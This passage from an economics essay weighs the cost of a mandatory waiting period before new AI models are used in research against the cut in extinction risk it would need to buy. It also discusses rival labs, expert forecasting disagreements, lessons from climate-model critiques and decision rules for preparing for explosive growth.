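which means that output is about 2.6 percent lower from then on. With log utility, this costs each person 0.027 units of well-being a year, while being alive is worth at least 6. The wait pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.027/6, or a little over 0.4 percentage points. A smaller cut would be enough once people were richer, because v would be higher. If people were already twice as rich and θ were 2, 0.2 points would do.

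The next table gives the cut in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would justify other delays, using log utility and v = 6.

| Growth with AI | 14 days | 75 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 0.08 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

If a government expects a 75-day wait to cut catastrophic risk by 2 percentage points, it should require the wait at any growth rate in the table. The growth forecast matters if the expected cut is between about 0.03 and 1 percentage point. Even then, a higher forecast doesn't necessarily weaken the case for waiting, because AI powerful enough to produce 30 percent growth is probably also more dangerous.

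Nobody knows how much risk 75 days would remove. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 percent. If that is right, the wait would have to prevent about one catastrophe in 22. If the true risk is 1 percent, it would have to prevent nearly half of them, which is much harder to believe. There is some evidence that extra time is useful. Anthropic delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But that count doesn't show how many of the issues could have contributed to a catastrophe.

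The rule's actual delay would also differ from 75 days. The waits could add up because the rule would apply to every major new model, but researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait. Using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. If growth also took off 126 days later, the necessary cut in risk would be about 0.75 points. Gould and Bostock note that the 126-day delay is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

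Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog. On the figures above, such a short wait gives up so little that it is worth trying even if it reduces the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. The stronger objection is that the wait may achieve almost nothing.

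### Rivals and other omissions

The estimated cost of waiting is probably too high, for several reasons. It assumes that output never catches up, but if the boom lasts twenty years whenever it starts, the delayed economy catches up when its own boom ends 75 days later. The rule also lets companies sell a new model while they wait to use it for research, so customers would lose little at first. If most of the extra income from AI goes to owners of capital, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, most workers would give up very little by waiting. Jones also argues that weak links may slow AI's benefits more than its harms, which would reduce the cost of waiting further.

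Medical progress weakens the case for delay. If AI would halve the death rate from 1 percent a year, a 75-day delay would lead to the deaths of about one person in a thousand. Counting those deaths equally with deaths from extinction raises the cut in risk needed to justify the delay from a little over 0.4 percentage points to about 0.55. The background risk that concerns Trammell and Aschenbrenner adds only 0.02 points, based on 75 more days at 0.1 percent a year.

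The most serious omission is the possibility that rivals won't wait. Suppose the leading company has an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and a less careful rival will build it first otherwise. If the leader would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival a 30 percent chance, the total risk is 14 percent. If waiting cuts the leader's risk to 9 percent but also cuts its chance of finishing first to 75 percent, the total rises to 14.25 percent, because the rival is more likely to finish first.

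A law that covers every company in the country removes part of this problem, which is a good argument for legislation over voluntary promises, but it doesn't bind companies abroad. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also thinks the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would probably require an agreement with China, because it would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead.

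These positions are compatible, because a six-month lead would cover the delay that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day rule but not a slowdown of several years. In deciding whether to accept the short delay, a government would learn more from a good estimate of that lead than from a better growth forecast.

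## Choosing policy when the models disagree

Published models of AI and growth predict growth rates from 2.5 percent a year to infinity, and economists may take decades to agree. Governments often don't need to wait, because very different forecasts can lead to the same choice. A government can check whether they do by comparing the cost of preparing for explosive growth with the harm of being unprepared if it happens.

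### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose preparing for explosive growth costs $1 billion, being unprepared when it arrives costs $20 billion, and preparation prevents the whole loss. If the probability of explosive growth is p, an unprepared government expects to lose $20 billion × p, so preparing is worthwhile when p is above 5 percent.

A government that puts p at 10 percent should therefore prepare. If economists improve their models and the estimate drops to 6 percent, it should still prepare, so the improvement has no value for this decision. Knowing for certain whether preparation was needed would cut the expected cost by 0.9, from 1 to 0.1, because the government would pay for preparation only in the 10 percent of cases that required it.

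Real research gives something in between. A study that will move the estimate to 2 or 18 percent with equal probability is worth 0.3. Half the time the estimate falls to 2 percent, so the government skips the preparation and expects to lose 0.4 instead of paying 1. As with the payment system at the start, refining a growth model is worthwhile only if the result could move the estimate across the threshold.

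The threshold is also uncertain. If the loss from being unprepared were 8 instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 12.5 percent, and a government that puts the probability of a boom at 10 percent should no longer prepare. Estimating the damage a boom would do may be easier than estimating how likely one is, and would be at least as useful here.

### Equations far from the data

Choosing a policy this way requires a probability of explosive growth, and there is a strong case against taking it from growth models. Nobody has seen an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, so we have no estimates of σ or β from one. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at about 50 percent if AI can do nearly every task, and call any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. But they too warn against high confidence, because the forecast applies the models to conditions in which nobody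 has tested them.

One of their own calculations shows how much can depend on a single guess. In a model with no new ideas at all, growth passes 30 percent a year if an AI system that replaces one worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At the computing prices they use, an AI worker then costs $15,000, and saving a fifth of output is enough. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, the AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. If it does a tenth as many, saving 4 percent is enough. No amount of data on past growth can tell us which of these is right.

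The forecast that growth will probably stay near 2 percent also extrapolates beyond the data, since it assumes that an economy full of machines that can do most jobs will behave like one without them. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think confidence in either direction is a mistake. The objection is a reason to widen the range of forecasts, and where the threshold for preparing is as low as 5 percent, a wider range may well strengthen the case for doing so.

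It is also a reason to study something other than growth equations. Erdil and Besiroglu list questions whose answers could change their minds considerably, including what it would cost to build robots that can do most physical work and whether early AI systems will be so unreliable that companies lose money by using them. They think a thorough study of the economics of robotics could plausibly answer the first question.

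### What happened in climate economics

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. Integrated assessment models join a simple climate model to an economic model. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, calls the models close to useless for this purpose and their apparent precision "illusory".

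In 2011 Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review implied more than $200. They differed mainly because they used different discount rates. At a rate of 1 percent, $1,000 of damage 100 years from now counts as $370 today, but at 5 percent it counts as less than $8. Pindyck argues that once you have chosen the rate, you more or less have the answer, and "the model itself is almost a distraction". A modeller who already favours a strict policy can choose a low rate and present an opinion as a scientific result.

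Pindyck is even more critical of the damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost GDP. In Nordhaus's version, damage depends on the square of the temperature rise, but no theory or data rules out the cube. If both versions put the loss at 1 percent of GDP for 2 degrees of warming, then at 6 degrees the loss is about 8 percent with the square and about 21 percent with the cube.

Modellers often respond to such doubts by giving each uncertain number a probability distribution and running thousands of simulations. Pindyck replies that the distributions are as arbitrary as the equations. Three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, implied very different amounts that people should pay to prevent it.

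Much of this also applies to AI. Like the damage function, the elasticity of substitution between tasks hardly affects the results when changes are small but determines almost all of them when changes are large. In Jones's models of extinction risk, θ is the counterpart of the discount rate. Tadepalli's figure of 49 percent for automated research is the kind of number Pindyck distrusts, because a minister who hears it in a briefing will probably take it for the probability of an explosion.

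The parallel is weaker over short periods. Nobody can observe what 5 degrees of warming does to an economy until it happens, but officials can test the scenarios for 2030 against surveys of AI use well before that year. Pindyck's critique applies fully to forecasts of a singularity, but much less to a model whose predictions can be checked within a year or two.

### Forecasts without equations

A government that distrusts the models could ask experts for forecasts instead, but those also rest on assumptions, which nobody else can see. An economist who expects growth to stay below 3 percent because hospitals and building sites change slowly is assuming that tasks are strong complements and that the last ones will be hard to automate. If the economist wrote this view as an equation, a critic could ask how low σ has to be for the conclusion to hold.

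Pindyck takes this reply seriously. Since the equations are only the modeller's opinion, he would ask a range of experts for the probabilities of a few bad outcomes and put them into a model anyone can follow. In one example, GDP has a 20 percent chance of falling by 10 percent, a 10 percent chance of falling by 30 percent and a 5 percent chance of falling by half. The expected loss is 7.5 percent of GDP, and a reader can see how much each guess contributes.

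In *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, Metcalf and Stock (2015) still prefer the large models. They want any method to use the best science, be open enough for others to repeat, go through regular expert review, show where research would help most, and survive a challenge in court. They find that expert judgment fails several of these tests.

Metcalf and Stock (2017) describe a federal agency that allowed a coal mine in Colorado to expand and left the cost of its greenhouse gases out of the calculation, on the grounds that no standard method existed. In 2014 a judge overturned the decision because leaving the cost out amounted to setting it at zero. A budget office that leaves AI out of its forecast because the estimates vary too much is likewise setting AI's effect at zero.

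### Why forecasters stay apart

Pindyck expected experts to find it relatively easy to agree on at least a range of probabilities for extreme outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this for AI in 2022, in a tournament with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent, half the usual threshold for explosive growth, in any single year before 2100. The institute rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting what the other group would say.

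Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that superforecasters and AI experts moved further apart over months of discussion with each other. The median superforecaster went from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert stayed at 25 percent.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the dangers of AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise each other's arguments in a way the other side accepted. Their views still didn't converge, so misunderstanding can't explain much of their disagreement.

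Superforecasters are not economists, but Asterisk describes the same split between economists and technologists and attributes it to weak arguments. When evidence is weak, people rightly stay close to their priors, the probabilities they started with. The table shows how two people with priors of 2.5 and 25 percent should respond to the same evidence. A strength of 2 means the evidence is twice as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't.

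| Strength of evidence | Starting from 2.5% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 40% |
| 20 | 34% | 87% |
| 100 | 72% | 97% |

A growth model that explodes under some assumptions but not others is weak evidence about whether explosive growth is coming, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because economists could have written the same model either way. Asterisk makes this criticism of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Measurements of how fast AI research is speeding up could be much stronger evidence.

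The priors seem to come from what people compare AI with. Electricity and computers did not raise the growth rate of rich countries, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a typical new technology has little chance of doing so. They treat AI as an exception because it would let investment increase the supply of labour. Many economists prefer to extrapolate from the steady growth since the Second World War, according to *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, an account of a 2025 seminar by Besiroglu.

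The forecasters' track record does not yet show whose judgment to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

They also disagree much less about the next few years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey by the institute and its academic partners, covered economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent annual growth. Even when asked to assume rapid progress in AI, economists predicted nothing close to 30 percent. However, InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* notes that the survey prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have lowered the answers.

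Most of the disagreement in that survey was about how a given level of AI capability would affect growth, and very little was about how capable AI would become. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

### Averaging over the models

If neither the models nor the forecasters converge, a government has to choose a policy despite their disagreement. The table gives the total cost of three options in three possible worlds, using invented numbers.

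| | Slow growth | Fast growth | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Basic preparation | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Full preparation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One approach is to give each world a weight and choose the option with the lowest average cost. With weights of 80, 15 and 5 percent, no preparation costs 1.6 on average, basic preparation 1.25 and full preparation 4. Basic preparation still has the lowest average cost if the weight on explosive growth triples at the expense of slow growth. Full preparation is best only if that weight exceeds 60 percent, so the weights can be quite rough.

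The government has to average the consequences of each option, which are finite, rather than the growth forecasts. If one model predicts 2.5 percent growth and another predicts infinite growth, the average forecast is infinite however little weight the second model gets.

Averaging the models also requires weights that someone can defend. Equal weights would favor an equation that several papers share, since five papers using it would count five times. The American government faced this problem with the social cost of carbon, and a working group gave three models equal weight, which Metcalf and Stock say meant taking no position on their merits. The group reported separate results for each discount rate, and its revised estimates for 2020 were $12 a ton at 5 percent, $42 at 3 percent and $62 at 2.5 percent. Treating θ the same way seems sensible, because people disagree about it partly on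 moral grounds, and ministers should see what each value implies.

### Options that do tolerably well everywhere

A government that can't agree on weights can judge each option by its worst result. It should then choose full preparation, whose loss never exceeds 4. But it would make the same choice even if explosive growth had a one-in-a-billion chance, which is hard to defend.

A milder rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option does in a given world than the best option for that world. The maximum regret is 16 for no preparation, 2 for basic preparation and 4 for full preparation, so this rule favors basic preparation.

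This method works without probabilities only because someone has already chosen which worlds to include in the table. If we add a fourth world in which only full preparation prevents a loss of 50, full preparation has the smallest regret. An official who leaves that world out has judged it too unlikely to matter, which is effectively a probability judgment.

Robust policy needn't be cautious either. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that a central bank unsure how strongly its actions work should usually do less. If a one-point move is equally likely to have an effect of 0.5 or 1.5, the bank should make about 80 percent of the move it would make if it knew the effect was 1. But Metcalf and Stock point to later work in which guarding against especially bad models means reacting more strongly.

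In July 2026, hundreds of economists took a broadly robust position by signing a statement that called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories and Korinek and Cunningham among the organisers. The case for preparing did not depend on a shared forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, quotes the warning that it is "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next". But agreeing on which measures to fund is harder than agreeing to prepare, and a finance ministry still needs something like the table above to choose between basic and full preparation.

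### Rules that act at a threshold

A government can also pass a law that starts the preparation automatically when a signal arrives, like the income-support rules discussed earlier. Whether this beats preparing at once depends on how often the signal arrives in time.

In the first example, preparing costs 1 and being unprepared costs 20. Suppose the law costs 0.1 to write and maintain. Suppose also that if explosive growth is coming, the signal arrives in time in 80 percent of cases, and that if it isn't, a false alarm triggers the preparation in 10 percent of cases. The table shows the expected cost of each policy.

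| Probability of explosive growth | Do nothing | Prepare now | Wait for the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2.5% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 5.00 | 1 | 1.38 |

Waiting for the signal is the best policy for anyone who puts the probability of explosive growth between about 1.3 and 17 percent. It is also a natural compromise, because people who disagree about growth can still support the same law. Someone at 2.5 percent prefers waiting to either preparing now or doing nothing, while someone at 25 percent would rather prepare now but finds waiting far better than doing nothing.

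However, the rule depends on the signal coming in time. If it did so in only half of cases, the rule's expected cost at a probability of 10 percent would be 1.24, higher than that of preparing now. For a software-driven explosion, the law would probably have to use measurements from inside AI companies. The companies would then have a reason to stay just below the threshold or to argue about how to measure it, so the government would need the power to inspect their figures.

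A trigger is also useful only for preparations that take less time than the warning gives. A government could therefore build a payment system now and wait for the signal before sending money through it.
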